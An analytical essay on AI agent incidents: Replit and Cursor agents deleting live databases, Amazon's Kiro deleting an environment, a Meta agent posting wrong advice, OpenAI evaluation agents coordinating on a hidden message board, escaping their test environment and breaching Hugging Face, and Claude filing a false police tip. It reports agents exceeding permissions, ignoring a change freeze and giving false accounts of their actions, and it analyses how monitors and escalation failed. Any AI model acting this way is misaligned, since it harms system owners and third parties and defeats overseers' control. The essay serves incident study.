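A skeptic could call both deletions ordinary mistakes about permissions and backups, much as Amazon did in its own dispute over "user error". There is good support for this view. SaaStr, in its account, asked "Our fault?" about the shared database, and PocketOS had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. The suppliers' main remedies, separating test data from live data and making deletions reversible, were also conventional. A hurried employee or a faulty script with the same access could have done as much damage.

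The nine-second deletion is weaker evidence against this reading than it seems, because it would have been just as fast if Crane had ordered it himself. The agent's speed mattered more before the deletion, when an engineer would probably have stopped to check what was on the volume or asked a colleague. Crane was watching but had no chance to object, so Railway's 48-hour delay is a better safeguard than closer attention would be. It gives the owner time to object after the agent has acted, and Crane needed only minutes to notice.

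The ordinary explanation accounts less well for the agent's initiative. A script deletes what its author told it to delete, perhaps by mistake, but neither Lemkin nor Crane had asked for a deletion, and Lemkin had forbidden any changes. Unlike the wholesaler's analyst, who leaves the discount rules alone, an agent looking for a way around an obstacle may try whatever its access allows. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and the limit has to be in the systems the agent acts on. The skeptic is therefore right about the remedy, but the agent made the old weakness much more likely to cause harm.

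The agents' explanations of their own behavior are weak evidence of why they acted. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and Cursor's produced a long list of the rules it had broken. Both founders published these messages as confessions. But a language model can write a plausible account of its reasons whether or not the account is true, and Replit's agent was wrong even about the rollback, which was easy to check. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known this, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's claim about the data. Software without AI can also give false reassurance or false alarm after a failure, as Railway's interface did when it misled people about PocketOS's backups.

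Similar failures have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026) reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. News reports like these can't show whether agents delete live data more often than people do, which would require counting deletions by agents and people with similar access and amounts of work.

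Neither founder gave up on agents. Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day. By its 2026 conference, SaaStr was running with three people and more than 21 agents, or more than seven agents for each person who might check their work (SaaStr, 2026).

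## Amazon: changes that bypassed review

Amazon had much more protection against a bad change than SaaStr or PocketOS. It employs thousands of software engineers, makes its own AI coding tools and has a formal approval process for changes to live systems. It still had a series of failures between December 2025 and March 2026, and in at least two of them somebody changed a live system without the approval that should have come first. Amazon and some of its employees disagree about how much AI contributed to the failures.

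### An agent with an engineer's permissions

Cost Explorer, a tool from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, which reported the interruption in February 2026, that it lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro's solution was to delete the environment (the running software and its settings) and rebuild it.

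According to the Financial Times, nothing stopped the deletion because AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and because the engineers did not need anyone else to approve the changes. AWS would normally have required *two-person review*, a rule that no one may make a consequential change without a second person's approval.

In its public response, Amazon blamed "user error" and a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that an engineer takes on to do a particular job. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon stressed that only one service out of hundreds had broken, in one of 39 regions. It told Reuters that the event had interrupted a single cost-management feature, "not AWS generally".

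Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization before every action unless the user configures it differently. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the request goes to the person who gave Kiro the task. That person gets another chance to catch a mistake, but no reviewer is involved. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". It is unclear whether they had switched the requests off or approved them without much thought.

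The failure probably surfaced inside AWS. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and its staff wrote an internal postmortem. Customers may have noticed without contacting Amazon, since someone who finds a spending report unavailable might just try again the next day. The public learned of it about two months later, only because employees talked to a newspaper.

Employees described another disruption, involving the AI assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. So the company acknowledged the event but disputed which division it belonged to.

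### "User error, not AI error"

GeekWire used this phrase to sum up Amazon's defense, but the two sides agree on more than it suggests. Neither disputes that an engineer had too much access. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro was involved, but called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

The deletion would have failed if the role had been narrower, and it would not have been attempted if Kiro had proposed a less drastic plan. A second engineer might also have refused to approve it. The broad role, Kiro's plan and the lack of a second approval could each count as the origin of the failure, so asking for the origin does not settle the argument. Amazon chose the one that reflects least on a product it sells to other companies.

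Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. That is true of the permissions but less convincing about the deletion, because an engineer, unlike the agents here and at PocketOS, would probably have hesitated before such a drastic step.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites contrary evidence from an analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source software, in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as code written by people. The analysis came from CodeRabbit, a code review company that benefits from concern about AI-written code. It also counted flaws in code, which are a different problem from an agent taking a drastic step with someone's permissions. Amazon could settle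 the question by comparing incidents per change, with and without AI, on systems of similar importance.

A bigger problem with "user error" is that it places the fault at the team level, with the engineer, when permissions belong to the process level. If the role gave broader access than anyone expected, the engineer may not have known about it either, and more careful work would not have removed it.

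Amazon also mostly changed its processes. AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live systems that customers use) and trained its staff. The Decoder thought that introducing these measures only afterwards was hard to square with the claim of user error. That is a little harsh, since a company that finds a badly configured role has good reason to add a second check whether or not AI was involved. But the measures suggest that Amazon saw more to fix than one person's mistake.

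The Stack noticed that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule covered access for an agent. The wording also leaves a gap because reviewing access is different from reviewing a change. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon and the engineer then hands the task to Kiro, the colleague will not have seen the plan to delete the environment.

Individual users can similarly remove their own checks. Nolan describes how Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a live website and a database with years of course data while Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using it to update the site. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had over-relied on the agent and removed safety checks by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish. He accepted the blame, as Amazon wanted its engineer to, but he described a missing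 step in the process.

### Four incidents in a week

Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, had four high-severity incidents on its website in a single week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The figures for the two incidents most relevant here come from internal documents that Business Insider reported on.

On March 2, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Staff identified Q, the company's AI assistant, as a primary contributor. On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone made a change outside the formal approval process. Shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours.

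More than 22,000 users reported trouble to the outage tracker Downdetector that week (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon publicly attributed the problem at the time to "a software code deployment". Customers therefore saw the failure almost at once, though it is not known whether Amazon's own monitoring detected it first. Either way, the checks that come before a change goes live had already failed.

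The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting to the outages. In a briefing note, staff described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. An excerpt in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) shows that they also listed new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully worked out safeguards. According to Roytburg, the pattern went back to the third quarter of 2025.

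Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions of the document. The deletion has at least two plausible explanations. Staff may have investigated the incidents and concluded that the first draft was wrong, or someone may have wanted to keep an awkward finding out of a widely read document. Nothing published shows why it was deleted. Even an honest correction can leave senior people with a tidier picture than their staff started with, as happened in NASA's launch reviews. Treadwell, at least, was aware of the issue, because he too acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were incomplete.

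In a second public statement, Amazon said that the outages were separate and unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not say which outage this was, but it was probably the one on March 2, because that is the one staff had linked to Q.

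In the same statement, Amazon said the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to reconcile with an engineer following an AI tool's bad advice, though there is an argument for Amazon's claim. The wiki was out of date before the tool drew on it, which makes it a latent condition, and an engineer who looked up the page might have made the same mistake. But the engineer might also have noticed an old date or the name of a colleague who left years ago, clues that an assistant's confident answer can leave out.

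Outdated documentation is common in large companies. David Loker, CodeRabbit's vice president of AI, told Nolan that large companies also have a lot of legacy code with little documentation, which makes it harder for an AI tool to find the context it needs. An experienced engineer often knows which pages to ignore. Cohen and Levinthal thought a company could not simply buy this kind of firm-specific knowledge, and a tool that Amazon built itself apparently lacked it.

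### The same kind of advice at Meta

Meta had a comparable incident in March 2026. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The answer was wrong, and after an employee acted on it, people at Meta had access for almost two hours to company and user data they were not authorized to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours, citing The Information, which broke the story.

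A Meta spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled. The spokesperson also argued that the agent had only answered a question, and that the failure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". Amazon's defense was similar, and the same reply applies to both. If one employee's failure to double-check an answer can expose sensitive data, the process depends on every employee double-checking.

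The employee's own reply in the thread showed that they knew the answer came from a bot, and the footer had a disclaimer. Labeling the output as AI did not lead the employee to check it. The engineer who had consulted the agent might have caught the mistake, but the agent posted the answer before anyone had reviewed it. Even that is uncertain, because The Verge could not establish whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway.

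Tighter permissions for the AI tool would have been a good defense in the Cost Explorer case. They would have done little to prevent the failures at Meta or on Amazon's retail site, where a person with ordinary access followed bad advice and made the change. Preventing those failures requires a check on the change itself, ideally by someone who has not read the same advice.

### Why the larger outage matters most

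Amazon lost more than fifty times as many orders in the March 5 outage as in the one on March 2. If banning AI tools from its retail systems that week had prevented the March 2 outage entirely, Amazon would have kept about 2 percent of the orders it lost across the two days.

| Failure | Known role of AI | Check that was missing or failed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Agent deleted and recreated an environment | Second person's approval | 13 hours without one service in one region |
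| Amazon retail, March 2, 2026 | Q named as a primary contributor, probably through bad advice | Not public | About 120,000 lost orders |
| Amazon retail, March 5, 2026 | None established | Formal approval process | 6.3 million lost orders |
| Meta, March 2026 | Agent posted wrong advice | Approval of the post, and testing before acting on it | About two hours of unauthorized data access |

According to the internal documents, the outage that blocked checkout had a different cause from the problem with the outdated wiki, and a better model would not obviously have prevented it. Much of the commentary missed this. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes the six-hour outage, explains at length why language models give bad advice, and concludes that the trouble came from relying on "a powerful but immature technology" without safeguards. That may be a fair lesson from the outdated wiki, but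 it does not address the cause given in the documents.

The formal process that someone bypassed is an example of *change management*, the documentation, review and approval required for a change to a live system. Amazon had such a process, but it was still possible to put a change live without it. Despite its size, Amazon had the same problem as Jason Lemkin with his unenforced freeze. Whether approvals reduce failures in general is a separate question.

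Two outages can't show that process gaps usually do more damage than AI does, because the number of lost orders depends mostly on what broke and for how long. A small mistake in checkout loses more orders than a large one on a page that few people visit. Lost orders are also presumably an estimate of what the site would otherwise have sold, and some shoppers will have come back later.

AI may also have contributed indirectly to the March 5 outage, though nobody has documented this. Amazon has ruled out the use of AI tools in that incident, assuming its investigators could tell, but not an indirect effect. Engineers who produce more code with AI have more changes to get approved, and so more reason to bypass approval. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether", but this is one person's impression,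 and nobody has connected it to the outage.

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers by Roytburg's account, and another 16,000 in January 2026. The timing fits the prediction that established organizations are most exposed when they expand the use of a tool while losing people who used to check the work. But there is no public evidence that any of those people would have reviewed the changes that failed.

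AWS introduced mandatory peer review after the December incident, but within about three months Amazon's retail business had a far worse failure involving a change that had bypassed approval. Amazon has long investigated incidents through a "Correction of Error" process, and says it reviews them together to learn from each one. It also insisted, correctly as far as anyone knows, that AWS had nothing to do with the March outages. If the two businesses are that separate, a lesson learned in one may not reach the other unless someone is responsible for passing it on. This is an inference, since Amazon has not published what the retail teams knew about Cost Explorer or when AWS's new rule took effect. The failures were also technically quite different, but in both cases someone could change a live system without a second person agreeing, a similarity that is easier to see in hindsight.

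### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Treadwell told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the retail site. This was a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that engineers had to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. Directors and vice-presidents were to carry out audits.

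The reviews give someone a chance to stop a bad change before it reaches customers. Documentation gives reviewers something to examine and later lets investigators trace what happened. The audits involve managers senior enough to notice and act when a team keeps bypassing the process. Auditing changes after they were made would not have prevented the March 5 outage, but it might have revealed earlier that such changes were possible.

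Amazon selected the systems by how much damage a failure could do. The rules reportedly applied to any change to those systems, whether a person or an AI had written it. That fits what happened on March 5 much better than a rule about AI would have.

Accounts have long differed on whether there was also a rule about AI. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, citing an email from Treadwell. Ars Technica put the requirement in a headline, and the Wharton commentary later presented senior review as an established fact. Amazon told Rogelberg there was no such requirement. In its public statement, it also denied introducing "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools" and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

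Amazon's denial and the reports of the reset can both be true, because the reported requirement applies to everyone who changes a critical system, not specifically to engineers who use AI tools. The denial is harder to reconcile with the reported email. Treadwell may have proposed senior sign-off and then dropped it, or the newspaper may have misread a narrower plan. The reported passages do not settle the matter, so it would be wrong to cite senior sign-off as something Amazon tried, let alone something that worked.

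The distinction matters to anyone copying the idea because senior engineers are more likely to spot a subtle fault, but there are fewer of them and they already do much of the repair work. In a July 2025 survey by the technology company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30 percent of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 percent of junior developers. Sending every AI-assisted change to the same people could lead to hurried reviews like those that let faults through at the wholesaler. A rule for AI-assisted changes also depends on engineers reporting that they used AI, and asking an assistant a question, as the engineer with the outdated wiki did, might not count.

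Meanwhile, Amazon was pushing for more output. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider report from April, describes a goal for 80 percent of retail engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, up from about 60 percent in February. Amazon tracked weekly deployments per engineer, pushed some teams to triple their code output and expected at least 25 teams to increase theirs tenfold within the year. For example, a team that triples its changes and needs two reviews for each instead of one has six times as many reviews to do. Not every team worked on the 335 systems, so few may have faced that combination. But the same part of the company demanded both more output and more review during the reset.

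The 90 days from the March meeting would have ended in early June. There appears to be no public account of whether Amazon made the extra reviews permanent, relaxed them or measured their effect. The reset is therefore evidence of what Amazon's managers thought had gone wrong, but not of what prevents outages.

Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers that fall to put results for customers above how much AI an engineer uses (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*). In a memo to staff, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), senior engineers call measures such as AI adoption and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warn of harm if managers turn them into targets. They also write that these measures correlate well with the results that matter, and that they expect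 this to continue for some time. The number of reviews is a particularly poor guide to safety, because Amazon could have doubled it on its critical systems after the March outages by requiring two reviews per change, even if nobody read the code more carefully.

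## OpenAI and Anthropic: warnings that stayed within one team

Amazon's outages began with changes to live systems, but a failure at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under internal evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the preceding weeks. Most of what is publicly known about those warnings comes from two documents the company published on August 26, a technical report and a shorter post titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

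### Three warnings in six weeks

OpenAI writes in the technical report that around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. It is unclear whom the team told, or whether it held the *decision right*, the recognized authority to make a given decision, such as whether to pause or shut down a system.

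On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and discovered that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI has not published their reasons, but suspicious activity during a hacking test can easily look like part of the test. "Advised" could mean that the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run and decided against it, or that they gave an opinion to the researchers in charge of it.

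Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents brought down a piece of shared software in the research environment. Responders investigated the next day and found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the software offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8 the agents were on the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

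### Who knew and who could decide

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The team that had seen the board in May knew more but may have had no authority over the evaluations. This looks like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

The table shows who had the knowledge and who had the authority at each step. The decision rights column is partly inference, because OpenAI has not said exactly who could have stopped the runs.

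| Date | Who had the knowledge | Who had the decision right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team | Not public | None made public |
| June 27 | Responders to a security alert | Unclear | Let the run continue |
| July 5–7 | Responders knew of the compromise, and earlier observers knew of the agents' messages | Apparently the leaders of incident response | Repair the software and resume evaluations |
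| July 19–20 | Responders at OpenAI, then also at Hugging Face | Apparently OpenAI's responders | Stop the evaluation |

A gap between a research team and the security leaders explains reasonably well what happened to the May warning, but not the June one. The people who investigated the alert on June 27 were incident responders, and they had found the message board. Eight days later, the leaders of incident response did not know the board existed. The finding may have been lost between shifts, or between the on-call staff and their managers. OpenAI left the June 27 alert out of the timeline in its shorter post, so people who read only that post would think that only the team in May had noticed anything.

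The responders on July 5 seem to have treated the problem as a software break-in, which it was, and they responded as security staff normally do. Rebuilding the software also happened to clear the message board. But if the leaders had known that agents were working together to get around their limits, they would have had reason to ask whether the same agents would look for another way out.

OpenAI now says that agents' behavior can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A security engineer knows how to handle a compromised server, while a researcher in alignment, the field that tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, is more likely to see why coordination among agents matters. Cohen and Levinthal's point about overlapping knowledge applies because somebody had to know enough about both security and alignment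 to see the connection.

The case fits the heart surgery study's prediction about early warnings. The intrusion at Hugging Face began 46 days after the May sighting. The study's explanation is fear of speaking up, but there is no public evidence of that in this case. The team in May may have considered the sighting a curiosity, or reported it to someone who did.

Hindsight makes the early signs look clearer than they were. The July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents, and anyone who watches that many will regularly see odd behavior. To judge whether the May sighting should have stood out, an investigator would need to know how many other strange things OpenAI's staff noticed that spring and how many of them came to nothing. The July decision is harder to defend, because by then responders had confirmed a serious compromise, and the evaluations resumed within two days. OpenAI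 wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nobody connected this with Hugging Face at first. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and OpenAI's name had come up in its investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on July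 21.

The first signal therefore came from inside OpenAI in May, but the failure surfaced at Hugging Face, which recognized the intrusion at least four days before OpenAI recognized its own part in it. This fits the prediction about organizations that divide the relevant knowledge among their units.

OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to discover its role when it did. The July 19 alert came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which the company says played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, there might have been no alert. Hugging Face would probably have traced the intrusion eventually, since it already had a clue pointing to OpenAI.

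OpenAI took longer to stop everything than to decide to stop. It began to halt the evaluation shortly after the alert and blocked it completely on July 20. It had shut down the known work involving that family of models by July 23, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25. On July 29 it shut down one more version, which it had missed, showing that the authority to stop work is less useful when the person who holds it cannot find everything that needs to stop.

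### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI responded with technical security measures and changes to how it handles warnings. These changes add a protocol for misaligned behavior (behavior that departs from what the developers intended) to the company's existing plan for safety incidents.

The protocol will define which behaviors staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents, and how severe each one is. Under such a rule, the team in May would not have had to judge whether its observation was worth mentioning. The protocol covers warnings from employees as well as automated monitors, which matters because the earliest known warning came from employees.

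OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response, including security and safety staff. This would have helped on July 5 if the additional people had known about the message board or had thought to ask about one. The company will also define who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the decision to resume in July exposed Hugging Face.

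OpenAI's most specific rule covers the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, so uncertainty about the alert is enough reason to stop. On June 27, the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe enough, because the staff had traced it to real activity and could not have called it false. Whether it would have counted depends on the severity levels, which OpenAI was still developing in August.

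Pauses disrupt work, and if false alarms were frequent, people would learn to clear alarms quickly, which would create one of Reason's latent conditions. OpenAI has not published how often its monitors page people or how often a page leads to a pause, so there is no way yet to judge whether the rule works.

The alerts come mostly from software that reads a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI used such monitors on much of its work, but not on the evaluations in this incident. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors' detection of this kind of behavior after it knew what had happened. People had also given much earlier warning, since responders knew about the message board two weeks before the breach. OpenAI lacked obligations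 to act on warnings more than it lacked warnings, so the duty to pause may help more than the extra detection.

OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human decision. This would remove the risk that an on-call engineer underestimates a warning. It would also leave the judgment to whoever sets the thresholds, who would probably make it months earlier and without knowing the circumstances.

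OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes recommendations to management, and the OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. The company says its safety governance processes have covered the investigation and the remedies. It does not mention either body in its account of the three warnings, so outsiders cannot tell whether either had a chance to act before July 19.

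### Was there pressure to ship?

Some people who have worked at OpenAI say it puts product releases ahead of safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), Jan Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of "shiny products". Leike once led a safety team there but left in 2024 and joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he did not witness events inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times also reported that repeated reorganizations had frustrated staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business, and the company was preparing to go public.

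Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He added that OpenAI's most capable models had advanced faster than the company expected.

OpenAI's actions are better evidence than either side's statements. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI lost money and time to these delays in a competitive industry, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it ignores safety.

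The pause is weaker evidence about the Hugging Face incident than it seems, though. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that it says had no part in the intrusion, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already committed it to pausing development once a model reached that level. It wrote that rule before it knew which model would be involved or how inconvenient the delay would be. In June and July, by contrast, staff seem to have decided case by case whether to stop, and the evaluations went on.

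Pressure to ship also doesn't explain those earlier decisions well. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so no launch date depended directly on it. But the evaluation also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a purely internal model, and delays in testing can hold up other work. The quick restart on July 7 is equally consistent with a company in a hurry and with engineers who sincerely thought they had fixed the problem. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the messages sent before the restart or an interview with whoever approved it.

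Fortune (2026) noted on September 1 that much of the commentary on the published reports was about why OpenAI did not stop the evaluation and pause training after discovering the message board. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

### The reported end of the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the intrusion. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW, senior people in existing teams took over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and apparently nobody lost their job.

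OpenAI disputes the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, which had published its article without asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts have different people responsible for different risks, but they differ on whether this arrangement is still a team. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, lists the dissolution as fact and omits the denial.

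OpenAI calls the change streamlining. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW counts Preparedness as the third safety group that OpenAI has broken up, after its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July when the company moved safety work back into its research organization.

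The reorganization cannot explain the missed warnings, because the Preparedness team still existed in May, June and early July. There is no public evidence that anyone told the team about the warnings. A central safety team is of little use in a case like this if nobody has to report warnings to it.

TNW offers a fair argument for splitting up such a team. A central office can file warnings without acting on them, and experts who sit next to the engineers may learn about problems sooner. The objection is that nobody would then see everything. The events of July give this objection some weight, because the signs reached different people at different times and did not clearly belong to cybersecurity or alignment. Dividing responsibility by subject works well when a problem has an obvious subject. The head of safety could still connect the signs, provided that the new protocol delivers them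 in time.

The timing also created a practical problem, because an escalation rule works only if people know whom to call. OpenAI changed who owned which risk within weeks of naming the teams that must respond to a warning.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood works on ways to keep untrustworthy models under control. Three of their staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms they worked under.

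OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It also extended their visit twice after they raised questions about the data. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine OpenAI's behavior. Earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned remedies were all out of scope. Fortune (2026) reported on August 26 that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives a wider range, from June 26 to July 13, but says that virtually all the transcripts it reviewed date from July 7 or later. The June 27 alert was therefore within METR's date range but outside the subject of the review, and the May sighting was outside both. METR and Redwood also did not see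 OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the account of who knew what and who decided to continue depends on OpenAI's own statements.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report beyond the terms of the engagement. METR says that, except where the report notes it, the company removed nothing further that was important to the conclusions. METR also says its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who needs the company's goodwill to get in next time is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for such investigations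 of the worst incidents.

State officials can investigate without an invitation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other state attorneys general have also made requests. If the results become public, those inquiries could show who made the decisions in June and July.

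### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had a much milder failure in the same month. On July 18, the company was using its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. The model filled in a form to say it might have information about a real unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

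Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. The company notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Until then the police had not known that an AI model was involved. They searched their records and found the tip marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

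The spam label may have been the first signal, since it recorded that something was wrong with the tip, even though the person or system that applied it had not identified the problem. The failure surfaced at Anthropic. This is the reverse of the Hugging Face incident, where the first signal came from inside the company that caused the failure and an outsider was the first to recognize it.

Anthropic had spent the summer searching old transcripts for a more serious problem, cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but the scan missed one set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found this set in August while gathering records requested by METR, an outside organization, and that it contained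 a fourth case, from January.

All four cases came from tests built by the same partner company. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. As with the wholesaler's contract prices, the people using the system worked in a different place from the people who had set it up, and nobody checked the instructions against the actual connection.

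Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company reported in September that it had found no other case as severe as the four. A similar review probably also turned up the Philadelphia tip, since the police had not recognized it and so could not have reported it.

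Anthropic's newer safeguards would have had difficulty catching the tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person when the model aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. In Philadelphia, the model's assignment had sent it to the web page, and the form it used is open to everyone, so only someone who thought about what the form was for would have seen a problem.

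Anthropic published its findings on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides cases involving sensitive forms, it described others in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw or worked around limits on data access. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request, but the Philadelphia police made their own case public.

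Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company is also changing how it trains its models. It attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. That does not obviously describe the false tip, where the model seems to have met no restriction. The block on web access is the more relevant remedy for that failure, which most likely came from the decision to let a model act on random live pages with nothing to stop it from submitting forms.

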